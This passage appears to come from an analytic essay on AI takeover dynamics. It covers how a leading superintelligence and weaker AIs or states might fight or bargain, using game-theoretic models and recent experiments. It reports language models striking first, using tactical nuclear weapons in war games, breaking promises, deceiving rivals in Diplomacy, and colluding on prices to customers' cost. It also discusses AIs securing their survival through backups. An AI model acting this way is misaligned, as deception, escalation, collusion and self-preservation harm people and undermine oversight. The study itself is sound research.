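Delaney's objections are more useful than the total. China might fear a war with a nuclear power, or expect to copy American advances quickly enough that it has no need to attack. It might not believe that current methods will lead to superintelligence. It also has no clear moment to act, because the United States could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones, but it is still more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down.

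The United States could also keep going after an attack by hardening its data centres or spreading its training over many sites. Delaney points out that China might then merely claim to have hidden malicious code in an American AI. If the United States couldn't rule this out, it might not dare to use that AI in its armed forces.

Better security wouldn't necessarily make the world safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, spell out how they would escalate, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

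States are still far from a settled system of deterrence. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) called the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI a significant gap. The motive for sabotage is clearer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says other governments might fear that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival, which it calls "trampling".

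In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gave reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They would be more likely to risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, could add to the danger. Sabotage short of war still seems more likely than missile strikes, but it may delay a rival less.

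Threats might work less well once the leader is an AI that no government controls. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that such an AI is unlikely to weigh costs as a state does, and that sanctions, lawsuits or even bombs may have little effect once it has its own computing power and energy. The claim about weighing costs is less convincing than the one about bombs, because an AI that wants to survive has good reason to take threats seriously until it has backups in many places.

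### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence defeats its own purpose, even for governments that care above all about their own survival and security. They start from the racers' own assumption that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals have good reason to spy on the project or attack it. If spying lets them keep up, the leader gains no lasting advantage, and if it fails, they have more reason to attack.

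A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden leap in capability needed for a decisive advantage would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. If control succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI could use it against their own government, which could end democracy in a country that had won the race.

This wouldn't stop a state that expected its rival to race anyway. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, but a 20% chance of facing an equally bad outcome if it holds back and China builds one. A government concerned only with its own survival would choose the 10% risk. It would hold back if inspections convinced it that China's chance of building one was much lower.

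Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs in arbitrary units. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than one in nine, so a state needs only a little trust in the other to make holding back the better choice.

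The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before it held back too. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race even if it was certain of its rival's restraint. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think governments should value winning alone at much less than 10, since they might lose control of the AI or be overthrown by the people who run it. A leading AI that wanted as many resources as possible, and trusted its own copies, would have neither worry.

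## When a deal between unequal AIs holds and when it fails

Even a leader that trusts its own copies and fears no coalition usually loses something by fighting, so it should prefer some peaceful settlement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that rational states fail to reach one mainly because each has reasons to hide its strength or because one side may later gain by breaking the deal. AIs could face both problems.

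### The range of possible deals

Suppose the leader would win with a probability of 0.9, and conflict would cost each side 5% of what is at stake. Fighting is then worth 85% to the leader (90% minus 5%) and 5% to the laggard (10% minus 5%). Any split that gives the leader between 85% and 95% is better for both than fighting. In general, if p is the leader's chance of winning and the two sides' costs are cA and cB, the range of possible deals runs from

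p − cA to p + cB

The width of this range is the sum of the two costs. A stronger leader gets a larger share, but the range stays just as wide until its upper end reaches 100%, so an unequal pair can have as much to gain from a deal as an equal one.

When the two sides would lose little by fighting, the range of deals both would accept is narrower. If each would lose only half a percent of the total, the leader would have to get between 89.5% and 90.5%, and a small mistake about the odds could leave no deal that both would accept. Clifton warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict that badly harms people might do little harm to the AIs. Bostrom's digital minds, for example, can restore themselves from backups.

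Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. Both sides know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. The stakes can be divided as finely as necessary. Neither side prefers a gamble to a sure share equal to the gamble's average payoff. Whether a side has that preference depends on its goals.

### Goals and gambles

An AI that values every extra unit of resources equally will choose a gamble over a guaranteed share whenever the gamble has the higher expected value. Fighting is worth 85% to the leader in the example, so it would refuse a guaranteed 84% but accept 86% rather than fight.

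An AI with diminishing returns to resources is easier to satisfy, as with the telescopes and bridges. If each AI values its share at the square root of that share, and each loses 0.05 on that scale by fighting, the leader would settle for about 72% (the square of 0.85) and the laggard for only 0.25% (the square of 0.05). Possible deals now give the leader between about 72% and 99.75%. Fearon points out that two parties who dislike risk would have a range of possible deals even if fighting caused no losses. Here, that range would give the leader between 81% and 99%.

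A lagging AI that is content with very little is more likely to reach a deal, but if others know this, it may get no more than that.

Some goals make a split impossible. Suppose the laggard needs 20% of all resources for its project, and anything less is worthless to it. The leader would rather fight than give up more than 15%, so no split suits both. The laggard prefers its 10% chance of winning everything to a share it can't use.

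Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even these two have a better option than war. They could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, in which the leader has a 90% chance of getting everything and the laggard has a 10% chance. They would then save the 5%.

Dai gives an example of how a deal can fail. Country A would have a 90% chance of winning a war against country B, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They agree to roll a ten-sided die instead, which gives A the same 90% chance. If B wins the roll, A can attack anyway and still has a 90% chance of winning, so the agreement raises B's chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%. B could instead surrender at once and be compensated for giving up its 10% chance, but A could take the compensation back once it was in control. B has no reason to accept either deal unless something forces A to keep its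 word.

### Bluffing

Even if both sides could be trusted to keep a deal, they might fail to agree on one. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the laggard has a secret weapon, which would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 30%. Each side would still lose 5% by fighting. The laggard would settle for 5% without the weapon but hold out for 25% with it.

If the leader offers 25%, it keeps 75% and avoids a war. If it offers 5%, it has an 80% chance of keeping 95% and a 20% chance of a war that is worth 65% to it, for an average of 89%. The leader should therefore make the low offer and accept a one-in-five risk of war. The low offer is better whenever the probability of a secret weapon is below two-thirds.

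An armed laggard can't solve this by announcing that it is armed, because an unarmed one would make the same announcement. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Fearon says such warnings had little effect on German beliefs. A threat is more convincing if it is costly or dangerous to make, as mobilising an army is, but such a threat can itself start a war.

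Proving one's strength can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but revealing the plan would have helped Russia counter it. A laggard that knew of a flaw in the leader's software would have the same problem, since the leader would fix the flaw as soon as it learned of it. The leader could promise in advance to give the laggard 25% for revealing such a flaw, but the laggard would do so only if the promise were binding.

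Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects information failures to be especially likely between people and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two AIs might understand each other better, but better information doesn't guarantee peace. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, although the two sides usually know each other's strength and determination well after the first few years. In the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned what Hitler wanted. A laggard that could read the leader's intentions perfectly might learn that the leader would break any deal as soon as it could.

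### When the lead is growing

Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 90% now but will be 99% in the next period, and both sides know this. Fighting in the next period would be worth 94% to the leader and minus 4% to the laggard, because the laggard would lose more in the conflict than it could expect to win. At that point the leader could demand everything, and the laggard would do best to give in.

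It is hard for the laggard to trust any deal today because it knows the leader will soon be able to take the laggard's share without a fight. A split of 92% to 8% is better for both than fighting now, but the laggard could still lose its 8% later, even if the leader sincerely promises to keep to the deal.

The leader can hand over at most everything produced in the current period before its strength grows. Fighting now is worth 5% of the entire future to the laggard. If the current period makes up less than 5% of the future's value, the laggard does better by fighting at once, even though it will probably lose. The current period's share is that small whenever the laggard values each period more than 95% as much as the one before, as an AI with plans for the next million years easily would. Patience therefore makes peace harder here, although it made the trading relationship in Salib and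 Goldstein's model easier to sustain.

Fearon gives a general formula. Let δ be the value of each period relative to the one before, p1 and p2 the leader's chances of winning now and later, and cB the laggard's cost of fighting, as a multiple of everything at stake in one period. The laggard fights early if

δ × p2 − p1 > cB × (1 − δ)²

The formula applies only when the leader's later demand is less than everything. In the example that demand would be 104%, so the 95% threshold comes from the direct calculation instead. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so a very patient laggard would fight early over almost any expected increase in the leader's chances.

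Nobody in this model is malicious or misinformed. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked later. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, though Fearon thinks this only made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to states and finds a significant risk of war before one of them builds superintelligence, putting more weight on the commitment problem than on hidden information.

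### How large a shift is too large

In Fearon's model, the growing side dictates the later terms. Powell gives a condition for war that applies no matter which side makes the offers. When both sides are very patient, war is unavoidable if what the leader can secure by fighting grows by more than the surplus that peace creates today.

In the example, the leader can secure 85% by fighting now and 94% by fighting later, an increase of 9 percentage points. The rival can secure 5% by fighting now, which leaves a surplus of 10 points today. The increase is slightly smaller than the surplus, so Powell's condition doesn't rule out peace. A split that gave the leader 94.5% would be better for both sides than fighting, now and later, but it would last only if the leader didn't use its new strength to demand more.

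If the leader's chance of winning started at 85% instead of 90%, no split would work. The laggard could get 10% by fighting now, so it would need at least that much. But in the next period the leader could get 94% by fighting, so it couldn't credibly promise to leave the laggard more than 6%.

Splitting the same increase into many small steps doesn't help much if the laggard can see where they lead. A slow increase is safer mainly because it gives the leader time to compensate the laggard. If the increase took so long that the years during it made up a fifth of the future's value, the leader could give the laggard a large share of the value of those years, which would be much more than the 5% it could expect from a war.

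Powell shows that an advantage to striking first creates the same problem, because a side that holds off gives the other a chance to strike. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if it attacked first but only 80% of the time if the laggard did, and fighting would destroy 5% of the stakes for each side. To hold off, the leader would need at least 90% of the stakes and the laggard at least 15%, which adds up to more than there is to divide. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, since the powers of 1914 had already lived in peace with the same weapons. A first-strike advantage could matter more between AIs if the first cyberattack disabled most of the other side's computers.

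Keeping the peace also takes resources. If the two AIs together had to spend more than 10% of everything on guarding against each other, that would use up the whole surplus, and at least one would do better by fighting. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

If people control the leading AI, some of them may gain from a war that is bad for their side as a whole. Suppose that whoever governs a country gets 80% of its resources and the opposition gets 20%. The government has a 50% chance of staying in power if it makes peace and a 90% chance if it wins a war. It has a 90% chance of winning, and the war would destroy a tenth of all resources. Even if peace gave their country everything, the people in government could expect only 50% of the total, compared with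 about 60% from war, so they would reject any deal. In Powell's model, this happens because the opposition can't credibly promise to look after the people in government once they lose power.

### Concessions that make the leader stronger

A laggard could most easily give up resources such as chips, data centres and power stations, but the leader would use these against it. In 1939, Stalin demanded that Finland hand over some small islands, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

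Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which this problem doesn't lead to war if each small concession changes the odds only slightly. The stronger side takes a little at a time, always leaving the weaker side just enough that fighting is no better than giving in.

This kind of peace can still end in exclusion. Suppose that each AI's chance of winning equals its share of resources, and that the laggard starts with 10%. The laggard values each period 90% as much as the one before, and would lose 5% of the future's total value by fighting. In the model, the leader then takes half a percentage point in each period, and fighting never leaves the laggard better off. After ten periods the laggard has 5% left. Fighting is then worth nothing to it, so the leader takes the rest at once.

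A single large concession is more likely to start a war than a series of small ones. If war destroys a tenth of everything, Powell calculates that one concession has to shift the odds of winning by at least 11 percentage points to make fighting certain. Giving up a data centre would rarely shift them that much, but giving up the only factory able to make the best chips might. Handing over resources in stages can therefore prevent a war, but it doesn't protect the laggard if every transfer goes to the leader.

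The leader could also hand over some of its resources. Great powers that gained territory in earlier centuries sometimes let their rivals make similar gains, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. Similarly, a leader whose chance of winning a war was about to rise to 99% could give the laggard enough chips to keep that chance at 90%. The leader might then keep up to 95% of everything in peace, instead of an expected 85% from a war. This works less well if the leader's advantage comes from better ideas, because extra chips may not make up for them and the leader couldn't take back any ideas it shared.

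### Programs that read each other

A government can't show anyone a mechanism that will force it to keep a promise in ten years' time, but an AI might be able to. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied an idealised version of this in 2004. Each player in a game hands over a program that will act for it, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose both players submit this program:

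*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the peace. Otherwise, attack.*

Both programs keep the peace. A player that submitted a different program, hoping to attack a peaceful opponent, would face an attack instead. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so the pair forms what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. This works even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where players without such programs would both attack.

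Requiring identical code is fragile, because a single extra space would start a war. Later researchers found programs that cooperate with a much wider range of partners. One kind keeps the peace if it can prove that the other program will keep the peace with it. When two such programs meet, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both will find the proof, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. Another kind simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two of these could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of keeping the peace without running a simulation. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

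Such programs could make a leader's promises credible without making the laggard stronger. They can enforce any split that gives each side more than it could secure by fighting. In the first example, the laggard could get anything from 5% to 15%, and the programs wouldn't determine its exact share.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI could also make a promise credible by changing its own goals. A leader that made itself care about the laggard keeping 8% would have no reason to take that share later. The change would reassure others only if they could see at least part of the leader's goals. Miller and his colleagues add that an AI could use the same method to make threats more effective.

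### What an inspection has to establish

The theory assumes that the program each side reads is the one that will act. Hidden copies make that hard to prove, but the AIs may not need certainty. Suppose the deal gives the leader 92% and the laggard 8%, and a side loses everything if it is cheated. The laggard expects only 5% from fighting, so it should accept the deal if it is at least 62.5% sure that the leader is honest. The leader expects 85% from fighting, so it needs to be more than 92% sure of the laggard. The leader therefore needs much stronger evidence than the laggard, though it is probably also the better inspector.

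One inspection isn't enough if the leader is pulling ahead by rewriting itself, because the version that signs the deal will soon be replaced. The deal has to bind every later version, and the laggard has to be able to check that it does, even as the leader becomes harder to understand. The two could avoid repeated inspections by building a successor together, but they would have to finish it before the leader advanced so far that the deal no longer held.

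### Rushing to commit first

AIs that were good at making binding promises would also be good at making binding threats. In the first example, a deal gives the two sides 10 percentage points to divide. Suppose the laggard irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 14%, and the leader finds out before making any commitment of its own. The leader can now have 86% in peace or an expected 85% from a war, so it gives in, and the much weaker AI gets 9 of the 10 points.

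Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries about what happens when both sides see this opportunity. He describes agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, even in a situation someone created maliciously, as "cravenly submissive" to any commitment they already know about. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, possibly before thinking carefully about what to commit to. If the leader locks in a demand for 94% and the laggard locks in a demand for 14%, the demands total 108% and the two must fight. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* has a similar example in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% before either has seen the other's.

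Conditional commitments could help. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two sides disagree. An AI with such a program doesn't have to choose between making a rigid demand and surrendering to whoever commits first. But two such programs can still clash if they define a fair share differently, which seems especially likely when the AIs are unequal. The laggard might demand half while the leader demands a share that reflects its strength.

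An AI could also refuse to find out what the other has committed to. If the laggard knows the leader won't learn of a threat in time to change course, it has less reason to make one. DiGiovanni notes that this refusal is risky because the other AI might do the same. Another proposal is a compulsory delay, during which each side sees the other's commitments and can still withdraw its own. That could start a new race over when to withdraw.

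The agenda itself proposes making failed negotiations less harmful. The AIs would agree to replace war with something less destructive, but bargain exactly as if war were still the alternative. For example, they could simulate the war and accept the result. The leader would win the simulation 90% of the time, and neither side would suffer the 5% loss from a real war. Like Dai's die roll, this depends on software that stops the leader from attacking if it loses.

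An early AI might make an irrevocable commitment before it understood the problem of commitment races, or its human developers might make one on its behalf. Perhaps any AI intelligent enough to dominate the world would also be intelligent enough to stay out of such a race, but skill at engineering or planning doesn't guarantee that.

### Does the laggard have a reason to concede?

A deal can hold without enforcement if the leader gets more from it than it expects from a war. For example, a leader that has 92% by agreement and could expect only 85% from a war would lose by attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the laggard has no reason to concede anything because the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards, but this isn't true in general.

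Their argument is much stronger when the lead is growing, as they expect it might be, or when the concession itself adds to the leader's power. Once the leader's chance of winning reaches 99%, fighting is worth 94% to it, so the agreed 92% is no longer enough to keep it from fighting.

But the argument fails if the deal binds the leader and all its later versions. The laggard could then keep 8% for good, which is better than the 5% it could expect from fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein partly allow for this. They make an exception for AIs designed to keep bargains, and they accept that large gains from trade might also give the leader a reason to keep its word.

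Even an enforceable deal can't help a laggard that has nothing to bargain with, which would be the case if a purely self-interested leader was certain to win and could fight without using up any resources. In general, such a leader would give up at most a share of resources equal to its chance of losing plus the share it would use up by fighting. If it was 99.9% sure of winning and fighting would use up 0.1%, the laggard could get at most 0.2%. That might still be plenty for an AI with modest goals, since 0.2% of the sun's energy is more than two million times what reaches the Earth.

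| Condition | Effect on a deal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting is costly for both sides | More likely | The range of possible deals is as wide as the two costs combined |
| Both AIs have diminishing returns to resources | More likely | Each prefers a sure share to a gamble |
| One AI needs more than the other will give up | Less likely | Only a binding lottery could satisfy both |
| The laggard may have a secret weapon | Less likely | The leader may risk a low offer |
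| The lead is growing quickly | Less likely | The leader will soon be able to demand more |
| Striking first greatly improves the odds | Less likely | Both sides need a larger share to hold off |
| Resources change hands in small steps | War less likely | The laggard may still lose everything gradually |
| Each AI can verify the other and its later versions | More likely | Promises remain credible as the lead grows |
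| Each AI can commit before seeing the other's demand | Less likely | The two may lock in incompatible demands |
| The laggard expects an attack whatever it concedes | Less likely, unless the deal is enforceable | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument depends on the leader being free to attack later |
| The leader is certain to win at no cost | Very unlikely | Even an enforceable deal offers the leader nothing |

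## What present AI systems do when their interests conflict

Researchers can put language models in positions that resemble a superintelligence's choice between attacking a laggard and bargaining with it, though no present AI faces that choice. They tell a model that it leads a country, sells a product or shares a resource with others, give it rivals, and record what it does. Few of these experiments use the strongest models of late 2026, and hardly any give one agent a large lead. The experiments test separate parts of the argument, such as whether fear leads to first strikes and whether agents keep promises that nobody enforces.

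### Do stronger agents attack?

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, offered models a choice between attacking and doing nothing. As in Salib and Goldstein's game between humanity and an AI, the best outcome is to attack a peaceful opponent and the worst is to be attacked while doing nothing. But here the agents play again after each peaceful round, up to ten times, and the first attack ends the game. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in each of four versions:

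| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents that don't know how long the game lasts | 65% |
| The same, but with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no messages | 81% |
| Two agents that know the game lasts ten rounds | 100% |

The last row fits Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade keeps the peace only if it has no fixed end. Many agents in those games reasoned backwards from the tenth round, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first round. Most attacks in the other versions also came in the first round, before either side had learned anything about its opponent. GPT-5's stated reason for one of these attacks was to avoid the worst outcome.

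Across all versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked a single opponent unless it knew when the game would end.

Chupilkin's agents are equally strong, so their first strikes are evidence about fear, not about what an agent with a lead would do. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closer to an unequal contest. Four agents take money from a shared pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapses for good if less than $12 remains. In one version, one agent is a "king" who moves last and can take everything the other three have left.

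In Borah's main results, five of the six models kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run with four equal agents. When one agent was a king, who moves last and can take everything, only GPT-4o did. GPT-5 succeeded in every run among equals and in every run with a "boss", who moves last but can take no more than anyone else. It never succeeded with a king, and its pool then lasted less than four rounds on average. So GPT-5's pool collapsed because the king could take everything, not because the king moved last.

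Emptying the pool was bad for the king too. Each agent earns a point for every $3 it takes, plus points equal to a quarter of the dollars that remain. A king that took all $120 in the first round would earn 40 points, but if nobody took anything, each agent would earn 30 points in every round and 360 over the whole game. Emptying the pool therefore looks more like short-sightedness than a calculated attempt to get rid of rivals. The more successful kings were more patient. In runs with GPT-4o and o3 that lasted to the end, the king took little until the final round, then took a large share when doing so could no longer reduce its later earnings.

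*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most elaborate experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. One power had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

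Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents in the simulation escalated the actions it had chosen. Opponents backed down after a nuclear threat or strike only about a quarter of the time.

Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. In Fearon's theory, a side that expects to lose should prefer a small guaranteed share to a war, but these models kept fighting or, at most, reduced their violence. The rules may be partly responsible, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a compromise that suited both sides would not have counted as a success for either.

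In every game where one power was rising and the other declining, Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted, as the commitment problem predicts. But the rising power was told in the scenario that its opportunity might not come again, so the models were partly repeating their instructions, and the result supports the theory less than it seems to.

More strength didn't reliably make a model more aggressive. In its four games against other models without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal but held back and lost every time. With a deadline, it won six of eight because it escalated much further when it would otherwise have run out of time. A leader's behaviour could similarly depend on whether it thinks its lead is about to end.

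### Do weaker agents unite?

The board game Diplomacy is a natural test because seven European powers negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had a series of models each play 20 games as France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small.

For almost every model, France's relations with the other powers got worse as it gained territory. The paper describes the ratings of these relations in one place as the other powers' opinion of France and in another as France's opinion of them. If they measure the other powers' opinion, the result fits balance-of-power theory, which predicts that states will turn against a growing threat. If they measure France's opinion, the result shows that the leader became more hostile, which is little evidence about whether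 its rivals would unite.

OpenAI's o3 was good at staying on friendly terms while building a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that its friendships held it back by making it reluctant to take territory from allies. When they removed negotiations to test this, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With negotiations, its lead was only 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. If they are right, agreements can restrain a stronger agent even when nobody enforces them.

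Another of their experiments began with the other powers allied against Turkey. They all considered it an enemy, and it had one round of negotiations to change their minds. Lies and apologies worked noticeably better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. This recalls how Qin broke up the alliances against it, but Turkey was close to defeat and had no lead. A small model, Mistral-Small, played all the powers Turkey had to persuade, and a more capable model might have been harder to fool.

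Chupilkin's games with three agents are even weaker evidence, because two agents couldn't ally against the third. All three attacked at once in 33 of the 65 games that ended in war. That fits the historical finding that systems with three great powers are unusually warlike, but it doesn't show what agents do when they can form an alliance. Borah's weaker agents couldn't unite either, because they chose without seeing one another's decisions and couldn't punish the king. So these experiments provide almost no evidence about whether weaker AIs would unite against a leader.

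### Do agents keep their promises?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models did what they had said they would do in six games, such as one in which a lake collapses if the group catches too many fish. Each model publicly announced what it would do, saw the other players' announcements, and then chose privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. In games with only two options, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by doing so.

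This figure probably overstates how often models would break a bargain of their own. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. Some of these breaches helped the model without hurting the group. Each game also lasted one round and had no penalty for breaking a promise, so a model couldn't damage its reputation or face retaliation. In most cases, the models' written reasoning didn't acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

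In Diplomacy, the models chose which promises to make. Duffy and colleagues tracked four models through eight games each and found that they broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. They broke 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral, but 66% to 76% of promises to support another power's units. Some of this may be incompetence, since the count includes failures to act and models often get the game's support orders wrong. Forgetting to send help is almost as bad for an ally as refusing to, but a smarter model would presumably forget less often.

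Payne's models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, matching its announcements 84% of the time at the lowest levels of violence, but at the middle levels it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records and still didn't adapt to it. This somewhat supports the warning that good behaviour in small matters is weak evidence of how a system will behave when more is at stake.

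Promises can help prevent war even when nothing enforces them. In Chupilkin's games, messages cut the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%, although any agent could promise peace and then attack. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance, which would rule out surprise attacks. In another, it replied to an offer of cooperation by announcing an immediate attack.

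Whether an agent keeps the peace should also depend on how likely it is to meet its partner again. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this with tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players that cooperate get 3 points each in a round, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose that the opponent cooperates until it is betrayed and never again afterwards. Ignoring the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds per match, the average number of points from always cooperating and from always defecting can be compared with what the models did:

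| Chance that the match ends after each round | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

In tournaments where successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out, Gemini stopped cooperating almost entirely when cooperation no longer made sense, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more. When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, GPT-4o mini was gone by the third of five phases, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. Both models are old and small, so the pattern matters more than which models showed it. Agents that keep their promises out of habit can lose badly to agents that keep them only while it benefits them.

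### Fixing prices without an agreement

Competing sellers would all earn more if they kept prices high, but each can gain by charging slightly less than the others. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (March 2026) tests whether language models do this. Pairs of identical agents that took future profits into account held prices 22% above the competitive level when they ran on DeepSeek-R1, and 57% above it when they ran on a newer closed model.

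Differences between the agents generally weakened the collusion, which is a reason for caution about deals between AIs with different goals. But differences in size could have the opposite effect. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger one sometimes set a high price and the smaller one followed, which benefited both at their customers' expense. However, the worst either model could do to the other was cut its price.

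*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that collusion becomes more stable when an automatic process keeps rewriting the agents' instructions to increase their profits. The agents also colluded in similar markets that were new to them. Developers might therefore produce colluding agents just by selecting for profit. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models shared network capacity or chose how much to produce. They cooperated more than standard theory predicts, though the results depended on the model and the prompt.

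High prices don't prove that agents are enforcing a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents may also charge too much because they misunderstand their market. In a real cartel, a seller that undercuts the others provokes price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. If undercutting earns an agent an extra $6 once and each round of the price war that follows loses it $2, the war has to last more than three rounds to deter it. Researchers can find out whether agents punish undercutting only by making one agent cut its price and watching how the others respond. The same problem affects any claim that AIs have made a deal, because two agents that leave each other alone may not have thought of attacking.

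### Does reading the other's code help?

Early attempts to make programs cooperate by reading each other's code were discouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the most successful programs ignored it.

Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were missing, and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code.

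They then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponents' programs. They told some agents to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, a population of cooperative agents was stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game where agents collected coins on a grid, the purely self-interested agents took over.

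Reading code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation. It's also unclear how much it contributed, because the main experiments compare agents given different instructions, rather than games with and without access to code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, then relied increasingly on how their opponents had behaved.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) tested this more directly by varying how much each program knew about the other. More transparency led to more cooperation. But these were toy programs, and the paper only predicts the same effect for language models. A laggard would need to understand the leader's network. Networks are far harder to read than the short Python programs they write to play a game, so being able to read those programs doesn't show that a laggard could understand the network.

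### Coordination that nobody planned

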